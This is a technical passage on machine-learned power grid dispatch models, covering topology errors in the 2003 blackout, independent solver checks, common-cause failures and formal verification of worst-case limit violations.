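| Time | Line | Loading, as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star | about 120% |

Overgrown trees caused the first three failures. Just before 15:05, the grid was still N-1 secure, meaning it could withstand any single failure. After the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, every other line remained within its normal rating, but the loss of Hanna–Juniper would now push another line past its emergency limit. FirstEnergy therefore had 30 minutes to reduce the loading, but its operators did not know that Harding–Chamberlin was out. Hanna–Juniper failed 26 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin, so they might not have finished in time even if they had known.

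MISO had received the breaker signals from Harding–Chamberlin. Its topology processor could not yet link breaker positions to lines, so the operators saw individual breakers change but not that the line was out. They discovered the outage when they read the logs that evening. A second MISO tool, which monitored selected lines, also treated Harding–Chamberlin as in service and therefore predicted no overload if Hanna–Juniper failed. At 15:36, MISO phoned FirstEnergy to warn about the consequences of losing Hanna–Juniper, which had tripped four minutes earlier. A learned dispatch model that took its topology from MISO's programs that afternoon would have received the same wrong network.

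The outdated picture also led operators to reject correct information. The neighbouring utility AEP phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 and again at 15:19 to report that Star–South Canton had briefly tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and concluded there was no problem. At 15:42, an operator finally told the computer staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating.

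As each large line failed, its power moved to the smaller 138 kV lines. Sixteen of these eventually failed, the first at 15:39. At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line because its high current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. This cut the last 345 kV route from eastern to northern Ohio. Lines and generators then tripped across the northeast, and by 16:12 parts of the United States and Canada had split into electrical islands.

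Better dispatch alone could not have relieved the overloads. According to the Task Force, FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting off 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped. FirstEnergy also used an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA (megavolt-amperes, which combine real and reactive power) for that line, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076 MVA. Investigators could not determine why FirstEnergy's change to the rating had not reached the others.

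The Task Force considered FirstEnergy's loss of awareness and the tree contacts the most important causes of the blackout, so topology errors alone should not be blamed for it. Working tools at MISO would have helped only if someone had acted on their warnings. MISO regarded its estimator as unfinished at the time of the blackout and had completed it by the final report in 2004.

### Models with the old network in their weights

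In *On the robustness of machine-learnt proxies for security constrained optimal power flow solvers* (2024), Popli, Davoodi and colleagues ran an early systematic test of models without a topology input. They used Nordic32, a test version of the Swedish transmission grid, reduced to 60 buses. For each of nine conditions, they solved about 10,000 cases of AC-OPF with N-1 constraints, covering the loss of any one of 33 lines or 19 generators. They then trained a small neural network on each condition to predict the real and reactive output of 23 power sources from the demand at 22 loads, and tested it on the other conditions.

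Two of the conditions had a line out of service. The measure was R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. When the model trained on the full grid was tested with a southern line out, only 10 of the 23 real outputs had an R² between 0 and 1, and those ten averaged 0.69. When a line in the far north was out instead, all 23 outputs were in that range, and their average exceeded 0.8. Both lines had a 175 MVA limit. Popli and colleagues attribute the difference to location, since the southern line is near the main corridors that carry power from north to south, while the northern one hardly affects those flows.

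The other two topology changes each took a generator out of service, and in both cases 17 of the 23 real outputs stayed in the usable range. When gas and import prices rose to two or three times their original level, 13 stayed in that range, as few as after some outages. Networks trained on the changed conditions predicted those conditions well, so the new dispatches were not unusually hard to learn.

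These averages overstate the model's accuracy because they leave out the outputs with the worst predictions. R² also does not measure safety. Both lines were among the 33 that the original dispatches had to withstand losing, so a perfect copy of the old dispatch would have stayed within its limits after either outage, though it might not have withstood a further one. The prediction errors therefore show that the model no longer reproduces the right dispatch, but not how many lines it would overload.

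Retraining for each network is possible but does not scale. The 300-bus test network has 411 lines and transformers, so there are 411 possible single outages and 84,255 possible pairs of outages, not counting the ways to split a substation.

### Models that take topology as an input

Graph networks don't need separate training for every outage, but they can still be less accurate on a network they have not seen. The models in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* were trained only on complete grids. Their cost gaps mostly stayed small when one element was missing, but the gap reached 6.9% on one 118-bus dataset, where outages moved the pattern of power flows furthest from the training data.

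Training on some of the changed networks helps a great deal. *Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested three models on a 118-bus network with one line or generator missing. One of the established designs came about 20 times closer to a feasible dispatch after training on such cases. The paper's own model, which corrects a DC-OPF solution, needed this training less. Without it, the model was about a quarter as far from feasibility as the other two, probably because the DC-OPF solver can account for the outage before the neural network runs.

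Learned power flow models, which do not choose the dispatch, seem to be less affected by changes in topology. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) tested one model on 13 networks with random pairs of lines missing. On the smallest network, which has 14 buses, the average voltage error roughly doubled, but only to 0.07% of the nominal value.

### Loop-OPF

Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Loop-OPF*, keep the network out of the trained weights altogether. Their model repeats one step of a conventional optimisation method, called primal-dual hybrid gradient, hundreds or thousands of times. For the three-bus network with linear costs, each pass would update a price λ for balancing supply and demand, a price ν for using line 1–3, and the two generator outputs:

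λ ← λ + a (P₁ + P₂ − 300)

ν ← max(0, ν + b (s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ − 180))

Pᵢ ← Pᵢ − τ (cᵢ + λ + sᵢν), kept within the generator's range.

Here cᵢ is generator i's cost, and sᵢ is the share of its output that flows over line 1–3. The step sizes a, b and τ determine how much each pass changes the values. If the line is overloaded, ν rises, which reduces the output of the generators that load it most.

With all lines in service, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the loop can settle only at a dispatch of 240/60 MW. If line 1–2 opens, the shares become 1 and 0, and the loop can settle only at 180/120 MW. The formulas and step sizes stay the same, so the model needs no retraining.

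Chehade and Zhu prove that if the loop converges when solving a DC-OPF problem that meets standard conditions, the result is the cheapest feasible dispatch. The proof holds for whatever network the model receives. If the record still shows line 1–2 as closed, the loop settles at 240/60 MW, which is optimal for the recorded network but overloads the real line by 60 MW.

The researchers tested Loop-OPF on four networks of 300 to 9,241 buses. For each network they trained it and two rival models on cases with no outage, with one of 22 line outages or with one of 22 generator outages. The test cases included seven new outages of each kind. Both rivals also received the correct topology after the outage. One was an ordinary neural network with inputs that describe the lines, a design from Falconer and Mones, and the other was a graph network from earlier work that Zhu co-authored. The table gives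 the worst overload in each case, as a percentage of the line's rating, averaged over 2,000 test cases with and without outages:

| Network | Ordinary network | Graph network | Loop-OPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-bus | 9.9% | 6.2% | below 0.001% |
| 1,354-bus | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 2,869-bus | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.0% |
| 9,241-bus | 2.5% | 17.6% | 0.35% |

Loop-OPF had the smallest overloads on every network, although the 2,869-bus result means little because that grid has almost no congestion. The remaining overloads come from stopping the loop before it has fully converged. With 8,192 passes, the average worst overload fell below 0.21 MW on every network. On the three smaller networks, 8,192 passes take about 13 to 16 seconds, at 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds each. This is fast enough for five-minute dispatch but far slower than an ordinary neural network, which needs only one pass.

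Another test required a single dispatch for the 300-bus network that would also stay within limits after any of 32 line outages. Loop-OPF met every limit in all 2,000 cases without repair. Two other learned models did so in 1.4% and 15.7% of cases. Any excess above 0.001 MW counted as a failure, which is very strict, but those models' worst overloads after an outage were too large to ignore, averaging 18.4 and 12.7 MW.

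Most of this success comes from the optimisation method, not from learning. Training sets only two numbers per network, which determine the step sizes. On the three congested networks, the trained version needed about half as many passes as the untrained one to reach a similar error. With enough passes, the untrained version was almost as good, and on some measures better. Chehade and Zhu do not compare running times with a conventional DC-OPF solver, so the experiments do not show that an operator would save time.

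The comparison with other learned models is also weaker than the tables suggest. In a separate test without outages, five rival models used training settings designed for the 300-bus network, even on the 9,241-bus one. Two produced cost gaps above 190% on every network, which suggests that their training failed. The strongest rival did better than Loop-OPF on the 1,354-bus network, with average worst overloads of 0.25% against 1.37%. All the experiments use DC-OPF, so they do not test voltages or reactive power.

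None of these experiments gave a dispatch model the wrong topology, and no published test appears to have done so. Researchers could easily build one by opening a line in a simulated grid, leaving it closed in the model's input, and running a power flow of the resulting dispatch on the network with the line open. The outcome is largely predictable for an accurate model, which would come close to the conventional solver's answer for the wrong network. A model's behavior is harder to predict when its inputs contradict each other, for instance when it receives the old topology together with line flows measured on the new network. MISO's estimator failed to solve in that situation, so the staff at least knew that something was wrong, but a learned model would still return a dispatch.

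## The independent solver as a check

A learned model returns a dispatch whether or not the grid can carry it, so the operator needs an independent check. Such a check tests the proposed dispatch using a method, and ideally data, that does not share the model's faults. The conventional solver is the obvious candidate because grid operators already run one and it works from the network equations instead of past examples.

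A solver can run four kinds of calculation, listed here roughly from least to most computation. A power flow shows whether the dispatch balances supply and demand and stays within limits now. Contingency analysis shows whether it would still stay within limits after a failure. A lower bound on cost shows the most that the dispatch could cost above the cheapest one, and a full re-solve computes the cheapest one.

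### Limits now and after a failure

In the linear DC model, a power flow takes only a few steps of arithmetic. For the three-bus network, the two outputs must add up to the demand of 300 MW, and the flow on line 1–3, which is 100 + P₁/3, must be at most 180 MW. The 246/54 MW dispatch fails because it puts 182 MW on that line. An AC power flow takes longer but also calculates voltages and reactive power. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues on the 300-bus network, a neural network's prediction followed by an AC power flow took about 18 milliseconds in total, while repairing a prediction with a solver took more than a second.

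A power flow on the present network cannot establish N-1 security, so contingency analysis repeats the calculation with each element removed in turn. The DC model allows a shortcut, which Chehade and Zhu mention. It uses fixed factors, one for each pair of lines, to calculate the flows after a line outage from the flows before it. If line 1–2 fails at a dispatch of 240/60 MW, all of its 60 MW moves to line 1–3, so the factor is 1 and the new flow on line 1–3 is 180 + 60 = 240 MW.

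Checking a dispatch is much easier than optimising one. In the earlier example of 2,200 contingencies, an optimiser must find a dispatch that satisfies all 22 million limits at once. A check only evaluates each limit for a given dispatch, which takes about one multiplication and one addition, so an ordinary computer can check them all in well under a second.

AC contingency analysis requires a full power flow for each failure. At 18 milliseconds each, 2,200 power flows would take about 40 seconds on one processor. A large grid takes longer than a 300-bus network, but the cases are independent, so many processors can share the work.

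### A lower bound on cost

A dispatch can meet every limit and still waste money. Measuring the waste exactly requires knowing the optimal cost, but a lower bound on that cost is easier to compute and often sufficient.

Take a proposed dispatch of 230/70 MW, with all lines in service and no security requirement. It costs $7,400 an hour. Now add an imaginary charge of $60 for each megawatt on line 1–3 and refund $60 for each of the 180 MW that the line can carry. A feasible dispatch never puts more than 180 MW on the line, so the refund is at least as large as the charge. The true cost of any feasible dispatch is therefore at least

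20P₁ + 40P₂ + 60 [(2P₁ + P₂)/3 − 180].

Collecting terms gives 60 (P₁ + P₂) − 10,800. The outputs total 300 MW, so this equals $7,200 however the generators split them. This proves, without finding the optimal dispatch, that no feasible dispatch can cost less than $7,200. The 230/70 dispatch therefore costs at most $200, or 2.8%, more than the optimal one.

Any price that is not negative gives a valid bound, but a poor price gives a weak one. At $30, the expression becomes 40P₁ + 50P₂ − 5,400. It is smallest when generator 1 supplies everything, so the bound drops to $6,600, which allows for a loss of up to 12%. A neural network can therefore safely predict the price, because the bound remains valid even if a bad prediction makes it too weak to be useful.

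The bound covers only the limits that went into it. The table compares four dispatches:

| Dispatch | Flow on line 1–3 | Flow after losing line 1–2 | Cost relative to the $7,200 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246/54 MW | 182 MW, fails | 246 MW, fails | −1.7% |
| 240/60 MW | 180 MW, passes | 240 MW, fails | 0% |
| 230/70 MW | 177 MW, passes | 230 MW, fails | +2.8% |
| 180/120 MW | 160 MW, passes | 180 MW, passes | +16.7% |

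The 246/54 dispatch costs less than the bound, so it must break a limit. The secure 180/120 dispatch looks far too expensive because the bound ignores the loss of line 1–2. Surviving that loss requires P₁ to be at most 180 MW. Putting a price of $20 on this limit and repeating the steps gives a bound of $8,400, equal to the cost of the secure dispatch. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) reports bounds that include contingencies for networks of up to 8,316 buses, but has exact optima for comparison only up to 617 buses.

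### Bounds from a neural network

Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, trained one neural network to predict the dispatch and another to predict the prices. A short calculation then adjusts the dispatch so that supply equals demand, and turns the predicted prices into a valid lower bound on the cost, using a method from *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization* (2024). If the cost of the dispatch is within a chosen percentage of the bound, the program accepts the dispatch. Otherwise it calls a conventional solver.

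This limits the loss on every dispatch, which a low average loss does not do. According to Klamkin and colleagues, models with average cost gaps under 1% can have worst-case gaps above 100%. In *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) distinguish this kind of certificate, which covers one case, from a guarantee that covers every input in a range. They regard the two as complementary.

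Klamkin and colleagues tested their program on 240,000 load patterns for each of three grids. On the largest, with 9,241 buses, the program was 925 times as fast as the solver when the threshold was 1%. The program ran on a graphics processor, while the solver's time assumes 24 ordinary processors working in parallel. The test resembles a planning study with a large batch of cases, whereas real-time dispatch needs one answer every five minutes. The solver's reported time works out to at most about 0.07 seconds per case on one processor, so a faster program would save very little time on a DC dispatch without contingencies.

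The certificate also treats line limits as soft, adding a large penalty to the cost for any overload. If the penalty is $1,500 per megawatt and the bound is $1 million an hour, a 1% threshold allows up to $10,000 of penalties, so a dispatch that overloads a line by 6 MW could pass. The operator still needs to run a power flow to check for overloads.

For AC-OPF, the bound takes an extra step because the problem is not convex. Researchers first replace it with a convex relaxation, an easier problem whose feasible set includes every dispatch that the AC equations allow. The cheapest dispatch in this larger set costs no more than the cheapest AC dispatch, so a lower bound for the relaxation also holds for AC-OPF. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes how to train a model to produce such bounds, and *PGLearn* (2025), a toolkit for learned OPF, supplies solutions that researchers can use to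 certify predictions. Ordinary DC-OPF cannot provide this bound because it is an approximation whose optimum can lie above or below the AC one.

### A full re-solve

A re-solve checks the learned dispatch and gives the operator a replacement. For DC-OPF, the solver's answer is optimal to within a small tolerance. For AC-OPF, *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (2026) uses the solver's cost as a reference but notes that it is not necessarily the global optimum. A learned AC dispatch that costs less than the re-solve may therefore be better or may break a limit, and only a feasibility check can show which.

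An operator who re-solved every dispatch could use the solver's answers. The learned model would then help only by giving the solver a good starting point. Klamkin and colleagues cite earlier work in which such starting points made the solver 2 to 25 times faster.

### What makes a check independent

A check that uses a different method from the model is still not fully independent if it shares the model's data, code or developers. Sharing any of these can lead to a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the check and the model.

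The greatest danger on a grid is that the solver and the AI use the same wrong data. When line 1–2 is open but recorded as closed, a solver that uses the record accepts the bad 240/60 dispatch, and the cost bound certifies it as optimal.

A measured line flow can reveal the error before the new dispatch goes out. If the generators are now producing 180 and 120 MW, the recorded network implies 160 MW on line 1–3 and 20 MW on line 1–2, but the meters read 180 and 0. With the same 2 MW meter error as before, each difference is ten standard deviations, so the operator has good reason to hold the dispatch until someone finds the cause. The readings must come straight from the meters, because the state estimator calculates its flows using the recorded network.

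A power flow solver is a better check on a neural network than a second neural network trained on the same cases, which is likely to fail on the same unusual demands. The solver isn't limited to a range of training cases. But a learned model usually gets its training answers from a solver, so the model and the check can share errors in the network data. If an engineer leaves a line limit out of the file used for both, the check won't catch the model's violations of that limit.

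A solver that shares code with the AI it checks can repeat the AI's errors, even if it uses a different method. If it loaded the network through input code like GridSFM-Open's, where Peng and Jagadeesan Nair found an indexing bug, it could test the dispatch on the wrong grid. A subtler problem is that a team that writes both programs can build the same misunderstanding of a rating or a rule into each.

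### Programs written separately

Different makers can still make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Its promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simulated anti-missile system from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

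Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result at limited precision. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults, which also occurred between programs from different universities. Version 3 failed on 94 of the 97 tests that version 25, from the other university, failed. Other pairs never failed together.

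The experiment used one problem and programs of about 1,000 lines or fewer. Knight and Leveson conclude that redundancy may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it is useless. A dispatch check also has an advantage over their programs because testing limits is a different and simpler task than choosing a dispatch. This probably reduces shared mistakes, but the experiment did not test it.

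AI coding tools make it easy to write many versions of a program, but the versions still share faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding systems, written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many computed the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Using different languages often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same tests.

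Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst groups failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs make. Similarly, a check on dispatch that is not fully independent is worth having, but its makers cannot estimate the risk by multiplying the two failure rates.

### How many bad dispatches get through

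A program that runs every five minutes produces 105,120 dispatches a year. If 0.1% of them are bad, about 105 are bad each year. A check that misses 1% of bad dispatches, independently of what caused them, lets through about one a year.

Now suppose that 10% of the faults disable both the model and the check. All of the roughly 10.5 dispatches with those faults pass, along with 1% of the other 95, for a total of about 11. In general, the number that pass is

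N f [c + (1 − c) m],

where N is the number of dispatches, f the share that are bad, c the share of faults common to both systems, and m the share of the remaining bad dispatches that the check misses.

| Faults common to both systems | Bad dispatches passed per year, check misses 1% | Check misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 10.6 |

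With 10% of faults in common, making the check ten times as sensitive prevents less than one bad dispatch a year, while halving the common faults prevents five. Spending on a separate source of topology data or direct meter readings may therefore prevent more bad dispatches than spending on a more precise solver.

These rates are assumptions, because no operator appears to have published real ones. The common share could be much larger than 10%, as it was for versions 3 and 25 in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Bad dispatches also tend to come in clusters. Eleven consecutive dispatches cover 55 minutes, so one wrongly recorded breaker position could cause a whole year's total in one afternoon. Most bad dispatches would cause no outage by themselves, but a cluster gives a second failure more time to occur while the grid is insecure.

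### Agents that simulate before acting

In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, agents can calculate the effect of an action before taking it. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 2020 competition. The agents operated a 118-bus network for a week at a time in five-minute steps. They could choose among more than 70,000 switching actions and change generator outputs. One track had an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines, and the other tested them on unfamiliar shares of renewable energy.

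All the top ten teams in both tracks simulated actions before choosing one. Most used reinforcement learning to pick a few promising actions, then ran a power flow for each and chose among them. Marot and colleagues remark that these teams did not fully trust decisions made by reinforcement learning alone.

Simulation could score well without a trained model. The runner-up in the renewable energy track simulated actions from a fixed list of 200 and scored 49.32 points, close to the winner's 51.06. This is a reason to keep the check, but it also makes it unclear how much the learning added.

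The simulations covered the current state of the grid, not future demand or line failures, so an action that passed was not necessarily N-1 secure. In the track with the opponent, 9 of the 24 test weeks remained unfinished. The agents also received the complete state of the grid, so the competition did not test what happens when the check uses an outdated record.

Teams used the same approach in other years. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes an agent that did nothing while every line was below 80% of its limit and otherwise relied heavily on simulation to check its suggestions. In *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), the best agent used a neural network to explore sequences of up to four actions and then simulated the most promising ones. If none of them relieved an overload, the agent raised an alarm.

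### The argument for checking every dispatch

The argument for checking every learned dispatch has four premises:

1. A learned model sometimes proposes an infeasible or insecure dispatch, and its output does not reveal which ones are bad.
2. Tests before deployment show how often this happens on the test cases, but not whether the latest dispatch is bad.
3. The harm from a bad dispatch can be much greater than the cost of checking all of them.
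4. A sufficiently independent check can find most bad dispatches before they reach the generators.

If these premises hold, the operator should check every dispatch before it takes effect. Checking only a random tenth would leave nine tenths of the bad dispatches untested.

The benchmark results for unrepaired predictions strongly support the first premise. The second premise would be weaker for a model with a mathematical proof covering every possible input, but even such a proof can be based on wrong network data.

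The third premise is plausible even if a bad dispatch very rarely causes a blackout. Running the check on 100 processors all year would cost very little compared with the billions of dollars lost in the 2003 blackout. That loss is an example of the possible harm and not an estimate of the harm from a typical bad dispatch.

The fourth premise is the least certain. It holds for prediction errors that a power flow or contingency analysis can detect on a correct network, but it holds for errors in the network record only if the check has another source of data. A rule that required only "a second solver" would therefore be insufficient, because that solver could use the same faulty record.

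Conventional solvers also produce bad dispatches from bad data, so comparing predicted flows with meter readings is useful for both conventional solvers and learned models. But a learned model without a repair step needs the independent check more, because a conventional solver already checks its dispatch against the limits it is given.

### Objections and replies

A check can use up the time that the model saved. On the 1,354-bus network used by Klamkin and colleagues, one version of their program was about 1,780 times as fast as the solver with a threshold of 1%, but only 1.9 times as fast at 0.5%. So many predictions failed the stricter test that the solver still did about half of its original work. Another version, trained without the 1% target, was still 168 times as fast at 0.5%.

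This is a good objection to a strict cost test but a weaker one to checking limits. A dispatch that costs half a per cent more wastes money without endangering the grid, so an operator can loosen the cost threshold and still require every dispatch to meet the limits. Testing those limits also takes less work than repairing a dispatch. Chehade and Zhu note that projecting a prediction onto the feasible set is about as complex as OPF itself, whereas testing the limits with a power flow involves no optimisation.

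The time needed for full AC contingency analysis remains a problem for very fast dispatch. Operators normally run the analysis on the present state of the grid, but a check has to run it on the proposed state before the dispatch goes out. If that takes most of the five minutes, the demand forecast will be several minutes older when the generators receive their instructions. A compromise is to run the linear shortcut on every contingency and AC power flows on only the worst ones. This saves time but can miss a voltage problem that the linear model does not show.

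A check can also reject good dispatches, even a perfect prediction if the cost bound is weak. The $30 price gives a bound of $6,600, so the optimal 240/60 dispatch appears to cost up to 9% too much. False rejections can outnumber correct ones because most dispatches are good. If the check wrongly rejected 0.5% of good dispatches, it would produce about 525 false rejections a year, compared with roughly 100 correct ones.

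Matching the tolerance to its purpose prevents some false rejections. A line that is over its limit by a millionth of its rating poses no danger, and measurement error is far larger than that. When a dispatch fails only the cost test, the program can call the solver, so a false rejection wastes some computing time. False rejections for safety do more harm if the generators have to stay at an old dispatch while demand changes. A high rate of false rejections is therefore a reason to improve the model or the bound, but not to let unsafe dispatches through.

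The check can fail to converge, as it did for nearly all of one method's 300-bus dispatches in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Such a dispatch may still be sound, but if the program accepted every dispatch it could not test, the worst predictions would be among the most likely to pass. It is safer to reject a dispatch when the calculation fails, which requires a safe fallback.

The solver is more likely to fail to converge when the grid is heavily loaded and close to voltage collapse, because the power flow equations are then harder to solve or have no solution. A solver that converges 99.9% of the time over a year could still fail often during a few critical hours. Operators should therefore test the solver separately on congested networks and after outages, when a bad dispatch would do the most damage.

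## Proving worst-case limits before deployment

A trained neural network is a fixed formula, so engineers can calculate how it behaves over a whole range of inputs without trying them one by one. This analysis, known as formal verification, gives an upper limit on the violation for any demand pattern in the range. Testing on samples finds only the largest violation among the patterns tried. Formal verification takes place before the model enters service, whereas run-time checks test each dispatch as it appears.

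Samples can miss the worst case because a grid has so many loads. The 118-bus test network has 99, so even if each load could only be at its minimum or maximum, there would be 2⁹⁹ combinations (about 6 × 10²⁹). Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* that the worst predictions lie at the edges of the input range, and random samples rarely land near any particular corner of it.

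### Bounds for a network with one neuron

Most of the verified networks consist of neurons that add up weighted inputs to get a number z and pass on max(0, z). For the three-bus network with demand D between 240 and 300 MW, one neuron is enough to predict generator 1's output:

h = max(0, D − 270)

P₁ = D − 1.8h.

Up to 270 MW, h is zero and generator 1 correctly supplies everything. Above that, the right multiplier would be 2, so the trained value of 1.8 leaves generator 1's output slightly too high. At 300 MW, the model predicts the familiar 246/54 dispatch. The flow on line 1–3 is

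(P₁ + D)/3 = (2D − 1.8h)/3.

Its true maximum over the range is 182 MW, which is 2 MW above the limit.

Bound propagation finds a ceiling on this flow without testing individual demands. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the formula. D lies between 240 and 300, so D − 270 lies between −30 and 30, and h lies between 0 and 30. The formula gives its highest flow, 200 MW, when D is 300 and h is 0. This ceiling is valid but loose, because the method treats D and h as independent even though h is 30 when D is 300. It therefore allows for an overload of 20 MW instead of 2 MW.

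A tighter method, CROWN, encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. For any slope a between 0 and 1, h is at least a(D − 270) throughout the range. The flow is therefore at most

[2D − 1.8a(D − 270)]/3.

This expression is largest at a demand of 300 MW. There, a slope of 0 gives 200 MW again, a slope of 1/2 gives 191 MW, and a slope of 1 gives 182 MW, the true maximum. A variant called α-CROWN searches for the best slopes, but in networks with many neurons, even these usually leave some gap between the bound and the true maximum.

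### Exact search

Mixed-integer programming, in which some variables can take only whole values, finds the true maximum. For the one-neuron network, it adds a switch b that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ D − 270, h ≤ 30b, h ≤ D − 270 + 30(1 − b).

These conditions force h to be 0 when b is 0 and to equal D − 270 when b is 1. A solver then finds the maximum flow, 182 MW, and the demand that causes it. A network with 150 neurons has 150 switches, which gives about 10⁴⁵ combinations. The solver can discard most of them in large groups, but its running time can still grow steeply with the size of the network.

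Venzke and colleagues used this method to obtain what they describe as the first worst-case guarantees for networks that predict DC-OPF dispatches. They studied seven grids of 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Their neural networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the average prediction error was below 1% on every grid. The table compares the largest violations in 100,000 sampled cases with the calculated worst cases, averaged over five trained networks for each grid:

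| Grid | Generator limits, samples | Generator limits, worst case | Line limits, samples | Line limits, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW | 37.2 MW | 120.0 MW |
| 57-bus | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118-bus | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW | 15.6 MW | 510.8 MW |
| 300-bus | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW | 692.7 MW | 3,449.3 MW |

Across all seven grids, the worst case averaged 6.7 times the largest violation in the samples. On the 57-bus grid, though, the search showed that no load pattern in the range would overload a line. The calculations averaged about five minutes on a laptop.

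One shortcut weakens these guarantees. If a neuron was always on or always off in the samples, the team fixed it in that state, which removed more than half of the switches. A load pattern outside the samples could still change such a neuron's state, so the search may have missed some inputs.

Venzke and colleagues also found that training a model on a wider range of loads than it would face in use reduced the worst case. When they narrowed the verified range from 60–100% to 68–92% for the same models, every worst case on three of the grids fell below a fifth of its original value. However, the narrower range excludes the highest loads, and training on loads above 100% is difficult because DC-OPF often has no solution there.

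A later paper, *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023), aims to speed up verification by converting the limits into extra neurons, so that a verifier can find the worst violation across all the limits in one run. This is possible because the larger of two numbers x and y equals x + max(0, y − x), which a neuron can calculate.

Finding the worst cost gap is harder, since the program has to compare each prediction with the optimal dispatch for the same demand. Venzke and colleagues found it for grids of up to 118 buses, but on the 162- and 300-bus grids their search did not finish within three hours. In 2024, Chen and colleagues simplified the search by comparing the prediction with any feasible dispatch, since maximising the difference automatically selects the cheapest one. Their program solved every case on the 57- and 118-bus grids. On the 300-bus grid, it took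 almost three hours when all loads could rise or fall together by 5%, with small individual variations, and did not finish in six hours at 10%. On a 1,354-bus grid with 20% variation, after six hours it had only narrowed the worst gap to between about $0.58 million and $236 million.

*Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) proposes a faster algorithm for finding the worst constraint violations on large grids. Klamkin and colleagues say the method combines a quicker search for bad cases in DC-OPF with specialised neural-network verifiers.

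### Training to reduce the worst case

AC-OPF is harder to verify than DC-OPF because its equations multiply voltages by currents. In October 2025, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, used bound propagation to verify AC models and also built it into their training. They bound each product of two quantities, x and y, using the ranges of both. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) cannot be negative, so

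xy ≥ ly + mx − lm.

Three similar inequalities complete the enclosure. During training, the program adds a penalty proportional to the upper bound on violations, averaged across the grid's components. Unlike an ordinary penalty, which covers only the training cases, this one covers the whole input range.

The researchers tested two types of model on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, with loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. The voltage network predicted the voltages at all buses and calculated everything else from them. The power network predicted generator outputs and voltages and used a power flow to calculate the rest. Bounds are hard to carry through a power flow because it repeats its calculation until it converges, so for the power network the researchers could verify only the generator outputs and voltages.

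After training, the team used a stronger verifier that splits the input range into smaller pieces when a bound is too loose. It searched for the lowest ceiling that the verifier could prove, within 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. The table gives the ceilings for the voltage network, in per unit, before and after adding the penalty:

| Grid | Real generator output | Voltage | Line flow |
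|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
| 118-bus | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300-bus | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793-bus | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

These large reductions are in the limits the team could prove, and the true worst case may not have fallen as much. A generator violation of 3,820 per unit would be 382,000 MW on a grid with a nominal load of 13,218 MW. Giraud and colleagues attribute such figures to loose bounds and the time limit. In 5,000 random test cases on that grid, the largest generator violation was 0.75 per unit without the penalty and 0.76 with it. The true worst case for the penalised model is therefore between 0.76 and 4.66 per unit. The penalty may have made the model easier to analyse as well as safer, and the results do not separate the two effects.

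The power networks broke no real-power limit in any of the 5,000 random test cases on any grid, but their worst-case ceilings ranged from 2.37 to 38.86 per unit without the penalty and from 1.14 to 16.50 with it. Part of the gap between the test results and the ceilings comes from loose bounds, so the exact results for DC-OPF are clearer evidence that random sampling misses severe violations.

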